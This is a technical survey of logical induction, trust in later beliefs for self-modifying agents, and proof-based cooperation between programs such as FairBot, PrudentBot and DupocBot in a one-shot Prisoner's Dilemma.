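No program can compute, to any chosen accuracy, a coherent probability function that gives the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) probability 1. If one could, another program could go through every sentence φ and pick either φ or ¬φ so that everything picked so far had positive joint probability. At least one of the two always qualifies, and the program could find one by computing the probabilities with increasing accuracy. It would then generate a complete, consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

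One-sided bounds cannot be computed either. A program that produced ever better lower bounds on the probability of every sentence would also produce upper bounds, because P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), and the two together would give the exact value. Mercier and colleagues conclude that probabilities computable only in the limit are of no practical use to finite beings, since nobody can tell at any step how close the current estimate is.

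*Inductive Coherence* had already noted in 2016 that no computable distribution is coherent, and had looked for computable sequences that become coherent in the limit. Being right in the limit is a weak requirement. A program that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, and then changes this to 1, would eventually be right about every theorem. To be useful, its probabilities should also be reasonable before it finds a proof.

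### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard for such intermediate beliefs. Suppose you know the code of a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, but you have not had time to run it. You are uncertain only about the result of a calculation, and ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is odd, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is odd, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of "1 + 1 = 2".

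The standard treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, a market prices every sentence between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Meanwhile, a slow process produces theorems. For PA, the theorems available on day n might be those with proofs of at most n characters.

A trader is a procedure that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day. The trader is efficient if it can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

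Until the truth is known, a trader's holdings have a possible value under each assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems found so far true. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such assignments, the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed floor but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

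For example, a market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail. A trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the theorem appeared. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. When the theorem "φ or ψ" appears, at least one set of shares must be worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this indefinitely.

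Self-reference makes it hard to set prices. Let χ be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ when its price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at any price. To rule out such traders, the definition requires the size of each trade to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then make no trade at some price in between.

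Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct a logical inductor. Their algorithm raises the price of any sentence a trader would buy and lowers the price of any it would sell, keeping prices between $0 and $1. Because the trades vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices are left unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain. For example, if it buys 0.5 − p shares of χ at price p, the unchanged price is 50 cents.

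To handle every efficient trader, the algorithm combines more and more of them into a single trader, with a budget for each. It then searches for prices, written as fractions, at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total possible gain over all days is less than a dollar. Brouwer's theorem ensures that the search succeeds, so the prices are computable, whereas the 2013 argument showed only that a suitable P exists. The computation is far too slow to use in practice.

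### What a logical inductor learns

A logical inductor's prices converge to a coherent limit. By the 2026 result, no program can compute that limit, but each day's prices are computable, and their errors cannot follow a pattern that an efficient trader could exploit.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes an enormous time to run, and PA cannot prove that it does so for every input. For each input n, PA can prove the claim by running the program. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives the claim about input n a probability close to 1 by day n, even if the proof will not appear until much later. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write out efficiently. If these probabilities, which serve as market prices, stayed low on infinitely many days, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying shares and waiting for the proofs.

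A similar result applies to PA itself. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor is nearly certain by about day n that no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer. It learns the same about any other consistent theory whose axioms a machine can list, so an inductor over PA can come to trust ZFC in this sense if ZFC is consistent. A proof-based agent using PA could not prove that a stronger theory is consistent.

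But the probability of the general statement "PA is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit, because PA neither proves nor refutes it and a logical inductor never becomes certain of such statements. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that some such limitation is unavoidable, because no computable procedure whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can become certain of every true statement of the form "for every x, ψ(x)" by seeing more and more of its instances.

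A logical inductor also learns about its own prices. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and, for each day n, a lower and an upper bound. On day n, the inductor assigns probability near 1 to the correct answer about whether that day's price of φₙ lies between the bounds, unless the price is very close to one of them. The margin around each bound where this can fail and the inductor's remaining doubt both shrink to zero as n grows.

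The exception allows for liar sentences. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. The price of χₙ on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows. An efficient trader would buy χₙ if it could tell that the sentence was more than 80 per cent likely to be true, and sell if it could tell that it was less likely. The prices therefore end up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. The share of these sentences that have turned out true keeps returning close to 80 per cent.

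### Trust in later beliefs

To leave a decision until later, an agent needs a view about its future beliefs as well as knowledge of its current ones. *Logical Induction* proves that an inductor's probability for φₙ on day n is approximately equal to the probability it expects, on that day, to give φₙ on a specified later day. The inductor therefore never settles into a pattern of giving φ a low probability while expecting to give it a high one the next day.

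A stronger theorem concerns what the inductor would believe now if it knew that it would later be confident. Let p be a probability, such as 0.9. Let I be a number that is 1 if the later probability of φₙ is clearly above p, 0 if it is not above p, and something in between if the case is close. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n. Then

Eₙ(φₙ × I) ≥ p × Eₙ(I),

apart from an error that vanishes as n grows, where φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose the inductor gives probability 0.2 to its later being more than 90 per cent sure of φ, and that no close cases arise. It must then give probability at least 0.18, approximately, to φ being true and its later being that sure of it. So, given that it will be more than 90 per cent sure, it considers φ at least about 90 per cent likely. This holds even if it currently thinks φ improbable.

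The fractional values of I are essential. Let φ be a sentence that is true if and only if the inductor's later probability for it is below 0.5. If the inductor learned that this probability would be at least 0.5, it should, and would, conclude that φ is false. Without the fractional values, the theorem would require the inductor to believe φ even though it could then prove φ false. With them, the inductor trusts its later beliefs except when their exact values would determine whether a paradoxical sentence such as φ is true.

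This trust resembles the reflection principle □φ → φ, with "I will be confident of φ" in place of "φ is provable". By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves □φ → φ also proves φ. The inductor's trust doesn't similarly force it to believe φ, because it can trust its later confidence in φ regardless of how likely it thinks that confidence is.

### Why trust does not give a tiling agent

For an agent that maximises expected utility, trust in later beliefs can be a reason to leave a decision to its later self. Suppose the warehouse robot must choose between two routes for a crate. It can choose now, or run further calculations and choose tomorrow. It expects the calculations to lead to one of two results, with equal probability:

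| Result of the calculations | Expected value of route A | Expected value of route B | Tomorrow's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |

Today each route is worth 0.6, the average of its two possible values. Leaving the choice until tomorrow is worth 0.8, the average of 0.9 and 0.7. The robot can work this out without knowing which route it will take, much as a parent must approve a successor without predicting its actions. But the robot must trust its future estimates, accepting today that if it will value route A at 0.9 tomorrow, then route A is worth 0.9.

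Logical induction supplies trust of roughly this kind, but several steps are missing. The robot's probabilities must cover what would happen on each route, including the one it doesn't take. If it becomes almost certain that it will choose route A, its beliefs about what would happen on route B have almost no effect on the prices, and traders have little opportunity to correct them. For a fully predictable robot, taking the other route is an impossible event. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's answers to questions about impossible events as interesting but unclear, and they state that the algorithm does not make decisions.

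The theorems also hold only in the limit. They guarantee that errors eventually become small, but give poor bounds on how long this takes. A robot that must decide on day 50 whether to install a new version of itself cannot conclude from them that its trust is well placed on that day. Even small errors might add up over an endless line of successors, and the theorems do not bound their total.

The self-trust theorem covers only the same inductor's later beliefs, but a successor might use a different algorithm, receive different information or pursue a slightly different goal. An inductor might learn from experience that such a successor's predictions are good, but that would need a separate proof. Tiling requires the parent to approve the successor's choices as well as its predictions.

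Since 2024, Abram Demski has pursued a research programme on tiling for agents with probabilistic beliefs that includes *Understanding Trust*. He has largely given up the proof-based approach because he thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and can avoid the suspicious features of the earlier repairs. He also thinks an agent that maximises expected value is a better model than one that must prove every action safe. He wants to prove safety properties of a whole system, show that its successors keep them under the most reasonable assumptions possible, and check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

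One objection to the programme is that full tiling may be harder than necessary. Researchers could instead fix the top level of a learning algorithm, let only the system beneath it become more capable, and look for guarantees about what that system eventually learns. Demski replies that researchers who don't know what algorithms the system has learned cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also doubts that guarantees about the eventual outcome are enough, because interesting learning systems would take too long to reach it.

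Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter where agents have to cooperate, though he hopes that Payor's lemma can replace Löb's theorem there.

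## How can two programs that read each other's code cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma?

Löb's theorem keeps a proof-based agent from approving a successor that uses the same theory, but it can help two such agents cooperate. Each agent needs only a proof that the other will cooperate in one particular game, rather than general trust in the other's proofs, and designers can write both programs to cooperate if such proofs exist. The program that prints "yes" if it finds a proof that it prints "yes" works the same way. The earliest cooperative programs relied on recognising the opponent's code rather than on proofs.

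### Cooperation between exact copies

In 1987 the game theorist Ken Binmore suggested modelling players as Turing machines, an idealised kind of computer, that exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their programs, before a game. He did not conclude that they should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his view, a rational player must cope with opponents who reason differently and be able to exploit their mistakes, so it cannot assume that it faces a copy of itself.

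CliqueBot checks this instead of assuming it. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 found the program independently. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, Howard wrote his version in BASIC, and McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and noted that two copies of the program form an equilibrium of the game between designers.

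The threat of defection that keeps both players from switching programs can also support many other outcomes. Suppose two designers agree on a pair of programs that recognise each other's code. If both programs find the agreed code, Row's cooperates with probability 1/2 and Column's always cooperates. Otherwise they defect. With the payoffs used earlier, Row expects 2.5 and Column expects 0.5. Switching to any other program would earn either player at most 0, so the pair is an equilibrium.

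Lance Fortnow in 2009, and Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet in 2010, proved general results of this kind, called folk theorems. Roughly, programs that can read each other can support any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent. Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz studied games with many players, where cooperation must also be stable against groups that defect together.

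Cooperation between CliqueBots depends on agreeing on the code in advance. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their programs differ by an extra comma in a comment, or if they use different programming languages or Gödel numberings. If two groups' programs differed only by that comma, each player would earn 2 in every game within its group and 0 in every game against the other group.

A designer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, provided that every program on the list would cooperate with it. But designers would have to anticipate one another's programs, and CliqueBot would defect against any program missing from its list, even a cooperative one. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out for itself whether an opponent will cooperate.

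### FairBot

Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y". FairBot, or FB for short, cooperates with X if PA proves X(FB), and otherwise defects. PA can verify this from FairBot's code, so for every opponent X,

PA ⊢ FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot's code refers to itself by quining. Its proof search has no length limit, so as an ordinary program it would run forever against an opponent that defects. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore treat it as an idealised agent that can consult an oracle about what PA proves. DupocBot doesn't need an oracle because it only searches for proofs up to a fixed length.

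It is not obvious whether two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Mutual cooperation seems possible if each finds a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual defection is also consistent, because a sound theory has no proof that a defecting program cooperates, so neither program would find one. Levine points out that the match looks like an infinite regress, in which each program waits to prove something about the other.

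Two programs that simply match each other's actions have two possible outcomes. If p means that the first cooperates and q that the second does, then p ↔ q holds both when they cooperate and when they defect. In 2011 Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge studied programs of this type by looking for pairs of actions consistent with both programs' rules. Two programs can have several such pairs or none. For example, there is none if one program copies its opponent's action and the other does the opposite of its opponent's.

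FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA has a proof of φ, FairBot finds it and cooperates, and this is provable in PA from FairBot's code. So PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ φ. Two FairBots therefore cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished 2012 draft.

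This short proof relies on both players running the same program. Barasz and colleagues also give a version for two FairBots with different code, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the sentence FB₁(FB₂) and B the sentence FB₂(FB₁). PA proves each line below.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | FB₁'s code |
| 2 | □A → B | FB₂'s code |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each |
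| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, from line 4 |

A similar argument for mutual defection fails. To apply Löb's theorem, PA would have to prove that if it has a proof that both programs defect, then they do defect. This requires showing that PA has no proof that they cooperate. That follows if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency. The two cases differ because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If a program instead cooperated unless it found a proof that its opponent defects, two copies would defect, by Löb's theorem.

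### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, X does then cooperate, so FairBot cannot be exploited.

Two FairBots therefore form an equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also argues. Each player earns 2 by staying with FairBot and cannot earn more by switching. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot earns 0, because FairBot defects too. A player who switches to a program that cooperates with FairBot earns 2 if FairBot finds a proof that it cooperates, and −1 otherwise.

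FairBots do not have to use the same theory. Suppose one uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two theories contradict each other, but both contain PA. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, each program has the proof it needs and cooperates. PA can verify this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both programs cooperate, and they do.

But a FairBot that uses the false axiom can be exploited by an opponent that searches PA for a contradiction and cooperates only if it finds one. The false axiom implies that the search succeeds, so this FairBot cooperates. If PA is consistent, the opponent never finds a contradiction, which counts as defection under the definition used here. A FairBot that uses PA avoids this mistake if PA is sound, because PA then cannot prove that the opponent cooperates.

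### PrudentBot

CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent. PA proves this, so FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, although it would have earned 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues don't consider cooperating with CooperateBot a virtue, though some designers might. Their deliberately silly example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate into a form that puts its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the person and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, and nobody would feel obliged to repay it by spreading the infection. Barasz and colleagues would judge the case differently if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it, or if people cared about the welfare of viruses.

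They designed PrudentBot, or PB, to defect against CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot. PrudentBot makes two checks on an opponent X, and cooperates only if X passes both:

- The cooperation check: PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The DefectBot check: PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The cooperation check makes PrudentBot unexploitable, by the same argument as for FairBot. The DefectBot check identifies opponents that cooperate whatever the other side does. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the check if PA+1 is sound. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and earns 3.

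PrudentBot needs PA+1 for the DefectBot check in order to cooperate with opponents such as FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, but PA+1 can, so PA+1 also proves that FairBot defects. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against its own copies, because they too defect against DefectBot only when a proof search in PA fails.

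Using PA+1 for both checks would bring the difficulty back. PrudentBot's copies would then search PA+1 for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and showing that this search fails requires PA+2, which is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. The DefectBot check must therefore use a stronger theory than the cooperation check.

Strengthening only the DefectBot check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. For example, the original PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, because PA+1 cannot prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. A PrudentBot that uses PA+2 for the DefectBot check cooperates with this FairBot. The change doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because it leaves the cooperation check unchanged.

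### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot base their choices only on what is provable about their opponents' actions. Barasz and colleagues call such programs modal agents, because formulas of the modal logic GL can describe them. More exactly, X is a modal agent if PA proves, for every opponent Z, that

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Here φ is a formula of GL in which every variable lies inside the scope of □, and Y₁, …, Yₙ are simpler modal agents whose matches against Z also affect X's move. An agent with no such third parties has rank 0. Any other agent has a higher rank than all its third parties, so the definitions are never circular.

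| Agent | Condition for cooperating with Z | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot (CB) | Always | 0 |
| DefectBot (DB) | Never | 0 |
| FairBot (FB) | □Z(FB) | 0 |
| PrudentBot (PB) | □Z(PB) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DB)) | 1 |

The second part of PrudentBot's condition expresses the DefectBot check, because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it.

A modal agent responds only to what its opponent does, so if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that two opponents always act alike, the agent treats them alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it cooperates with exact copies of itself but defects against a reworded version that behaves the same way.

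PrudentBot uses DefectBot as a third party because no modal agent of rank 0 can provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. The action of a rank 0 agent X depends only on how its opponent acts toward X. Suppose X provably cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates with X, as CooperateBot does. X therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, and it cooperates with both.

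### Calculating the outcome of a match

When two modal agents meet, each agent's formula contains the other's action. Substituting one formula into the other gives a single equation for one action, in which that action appears only inside □. By GL's fixed-point theorem, the equation has a solution that refers to neither program, and all its solutions are provably equivalent. The equation may also include matches against third parties, but these involve agents of lower rank, so we can solve them first.

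Take FairBot against PrudentBot. Let p be FB(PB) and q be PB(FB). PA proves each line.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ↔ □q | FairBot's code |
| 2 | q ↔ (□p and □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB))) | PrudentBot's code |
| 3 | FB(DB) ↔ □⊥ | FairBot's code, since "DefectBot cooperates" is refutable |
| 4 | ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB) | Logic, from line 3 |
| 5 | □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)) | D1, from line 4 |
| 6 | q ↔ □p | Lines 2 and 5 |
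| 7 | p ↔ □□p | Lines 1 and 6 |

Lines 3 to 5 show that FairBot passes the DefectBot check. Line 7 is the single equation for FairBot's action, p. Any provable sentence, such as 0 = 0, solves it, because PA also proves that the sentence is provably provable. All solutions are equivalent, so PA proves p. It then proves □p, and line 6 gives q, so both programs cooperate.

In other matches, the solution can be a sentence such as □□⊥. A single branch of one of GL's trees is enough to evaluate these sentences mechanically. With the branch's nodes numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on from the top, □A is true at a node if A is true at every lower-numbered node. As the numbers rise, the truth value of any sentence without variables eventually stops changing. If PA and all the theories PA+1, PA+2, … are sound, this final value is the sentence's actual truth value.

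CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's cooperation check, so PrudentBot cooperates with it exactly when PA+1 proves the false statement that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. Such a proof would mean that PA+1 is inconsistent, which is written □□⊥.

| Node | □⊥ | □□⊥ | PrudentBot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True | Cooperate |
| 1 | False | True | Cooperate |
| 2 and above | False | False | Defect |

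PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot. The change at node 2 also indicates that PA+2 proves this but PA+1 does not.

Two members of the 2014 team wrote a program that does these calculations and used it to check the paper's results. In 2026, A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Berns's library covers agents with unlimited proof searches and does not deal with the length of proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the library as the closest earlier work to its own formalisation.

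### Four programs compared

Each cell below gives the row program's action, the column program's action, and the row program's payoff.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C: 2 | C, D: −1 | C, C: 2 | C, D: −1 |
| **DefectBot** | D, C: 3 | D, D: 0 | D, D: 0 | D, D: 0 |
| **FairBot** | C, C: 2 | D, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C: 3 | D, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |

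If designers could choose only from these four programs, PrudentBot would be a safe choice because it earns at least as much against each opponent as any of the others would. FairBot does equally well except against CooperateBot. DefectBot matches PrudentBot against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but it misses the gains from cooperating with FairBot and PrudentBot.

### Why there is no best program

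No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X earns at most 0 against this opponent, while a different program could defect and earn 3. Luca Anderlini in 1990 and David Canning in 1992 proved related impossibility results for Turing machines that read each other's code.

This opponent recognises a particular piece of code, which a modal agent cannot do. But even among modal agents, Barasz and colleagues found three further obstacles to there being a best program.

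Modal agents can reward or punish behaviour towards third parties. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot meets this condition, so it earns 2 against TrollBot. PrudentBot does not meet it, and PrudentBot and TrollBot defect against each other, earning 0 each. More generally, if modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y.

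A modal agent may also be unable to distinguish two opponents that it would do better to treat differently. FairBot and JustBot both cooperate with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so they always act alike. JustBot's choice doesn't depend on how X treats JustBot. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else would therefore earn 2 from FairBot and 3 from JustBot. A modal agent has to treat the two alike, so if it defects against JustBot, it must also defect against FairBot, which then defects in return.

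The remaining obstacle is that each modal agent's reasoning has limited strength. For each number K, WaitFairBot cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot. If PA+K is sound, it is consistent, but PA cannot prove its consistency. FairBot and PrudentBot both need a PA proof that their opponent cooperates, so they defect against WaitFairBot, and it defects in return. A FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) cooperates with this WaitFairBot but not with one that has a larger K. Barasz and colleagues state, without including the proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot when K is large enough.

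They still consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some programs will ignore their opponents, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, and others will respond to sensible predictions about them, but TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. Their paper left open whether this distinction can support a precise and useful definition of the best modal agent.

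### Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed

Two DefectBots remain an equilibrium however many cooperative programs the designers can choose from. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if the original game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, programs that always play those actions are also in equilibrium. The FairBot theorem adds a cooperative equilibrium without removing the uncooperative one, so it is not enough to predict which programs designers will choose. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They point out that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and that even versions with limited searches might take impractically long to compute.

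Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues provide some evidence about which equilibrium might emerge. They included eight programs, among them CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, and used the payoffs in the table above. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although the starting mixtures were random and mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In some populations only DupocBot survived, but in most it survived alongside CooperateBot and a program that plays tit for tat.

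These results depend on which programs are available. With a library of ten programs instead of the original eight, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two matches among the original eight programs also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation with the eight programs.

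Cooperation could also be fragile if CooperateBots survive alongside FairBots and new programs can appear later. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot earns 2 from every match, as FairBots do, so CooperateBots can become common by chance. A new DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each FairBot. Once CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the population, DefectBot earns more than 2 on average and spreads.

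PrudentBot discourages this drift because it defects against CooperateBot. But FairBots and PrudentBots earn the same from each other, so FairBots could gradually replace PrudentBots and then let CooperateBots in. A population of identical CliqueBots does not drift this way because any newcomer earns at most 0 from them, but this keeps out harmless programs as well as exploitative ones.

In other games, players may want to coordinate but prefer different cooperative outcomes, and programs that insist on a proof of cooperation must still settle on one. Barasz and colleagues found that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn other finite games into coordination or bargaining problems but do not solve those problems. It is even less clear how three programs would agree to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the split.

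*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of a modal agent to games with more than two actions and games where the two players have different options. A commenter on that work thought the whole approach was increasingly outdated and preferred to study decisions with logical inductors.

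## Does proof-based cooperation survive limits on computing?

DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with its search limited to proofs of at most k characters. Unlike FairBot, it always stops. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. But Löb's theorem shows that a proof of mutual cooperation exists without giving its length. If the shortest such proof had more than k characters, two copies of DupocBot(k) would not find it and would both defect.

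### A bounded form of Löb's theorem

Critch's 2016 paper, whose journal version appeared in 2019, proves a form of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. It concerns a formula p(k) about a number k instead of a single sentence. In the simplest case, if a theory S proves that

for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold K such that S also proves that

for every k > K, p(k).

The general version allows other limits on the proof of p(k), such as k/2 characters.

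The theorem requires S to be able to represent every computable function, as PA can. S must also express a number k in about log₂ k symbols, as in binary, where a trillion takes 40 digits. Finally, S must allow abbreviations, so that a long expression needs to appear in full only once in a proof.

The most demanding assumption limits the length of the proofs S needs to verify its own proofs. If φ has a proof of at most n characters, S must be able to prove □ₙφ in at most E(n) characters, where E is some computable function. S must also be able to prove this fact about itself, which makes the assumption a bounded version of D3. E may grow quickly, but for any constant c, E(c × log₂ k) must be far smaller than k once k is large. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in real theorem provers, because the work of checking a line grows in proportion to its length, and Critch and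 colleagues assumed the same in 2022.

To see how the proof works, suppose that E(n) is proportional to n, and let m be the square root of k, rounded down. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas gives a ψ(k) such that S proves, for every k,

ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)).

The argument then runs as follows, for all large enough k:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most m characters. Then S can prove that such a proof exists, in about E(m) characters.
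2. Combining these two proofs with the definition of ψ(k) gives a proof of p(k). Its length is at most m + E(m) plus a multiple of log₂ k, which is less than k.
3. So □ₖp(k) holds, and the theorem's hypothesis gives p(k).
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that □ₘψ(k) implies p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k). S has therefore proved ψ(k) for all large k at once, in a single proof of some fixed length.
5. To get a proof of ψ(k) for one particular k, S only has to add a few lines that mention k. The result has fewer than m characters, and S can verify this, so it proves □ₘψ(k).
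6. By steps 1 to 3 again, S proves p(k).

Step 5 is why the theorem needs a variable k. Doubling k doubles the length of the proofs a program may examine but adds only one binary digit to the number the proof must mention. When k is a trillion, m is a million, while k has only 40 binary digits. A large enough k therefore leaves room for the fixed part of the proof, however long that part is.

### Two copies of DupocBot

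Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and the program cooperates. This follows from the code, so S has a single proof that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. By the bounded theorem, S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. If S is sound, two copies of DupocBot(k) therefore cooperate for every such k.

Almost nobody expects the programs to cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. Critch and colleagues later put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent predicted that the proof search would reach its limit and the programs would defect.

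A proof of cooperation can avoid the infinite regress that is the usual reason for doubt, and that two FairBots also seemed to face. Spelling out every level of what each program proves about the other would make the proof infinitely long, so it would exceed any limit k. The proof can instead use ψ(k), which refers to its own provability, to deal with all the levels in a fixed number of lines. It doesn't trace what either search does, and needs only the fact that each search would succeed if a short enough proof existed.

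Proof length is a poor measure of how long a search takes. The simple search described earlier goes through strings made from Python's 100 printable characters, and there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of exactly 100 characters. However, the bounded theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if the program tried the proof of mutual cooperation first, both copies would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two copies using a theorem prover with good search heuristics could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they leave the implementation as an open problem. A search tuned to one expected proof may take much longer when the opponent's code has an unfamiliar form. A failed search also has to go through every candidate, unless the program can stop early because it has proved that its opponent defects.

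### Different programs and different limits

The two programs don't have to be copies of each other, or even have the same limit, but an enormous limit can cause a problem. Suppose DupocBot(1,000,000) meets a version of itself whose limit is a number with ten million binary digits. Any proof about this opponent has to include that number, and might exceed a million characters for that reason alone.

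Critch therefore considers programs that search for longer proofs when the opponent's source code is longer. Such a program cooperates if there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates, where k is the program's own limit, ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, and G is an increasing function. The opponent's code contains its limit, so a larger limit makes the code longer and allows a longer proof. If G grows fast enough, any two programs of this kind cooperate with each other once both their limits exceed some threshold. If the proof system can verify its own proofs in a number of characters proportional to their length, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough.

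These programs can come from different designers and use different programming languages, so their cooperation is far more robust than cooperation between CliqueBots. But their code must be legible. If an opponent would cooperate but its code is too tangled for a short proof that it will, these programs defect against it.

Agents can also cooperate without being certain about their opponent. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, when two copies with q = 0.95 play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 0.9, and it is 0.9025 if their random choices are independent.

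### Two copies of CupodBot

CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. If S is sound, CupodBot never exploits an opponent, because it defects only against programs that defect against it.

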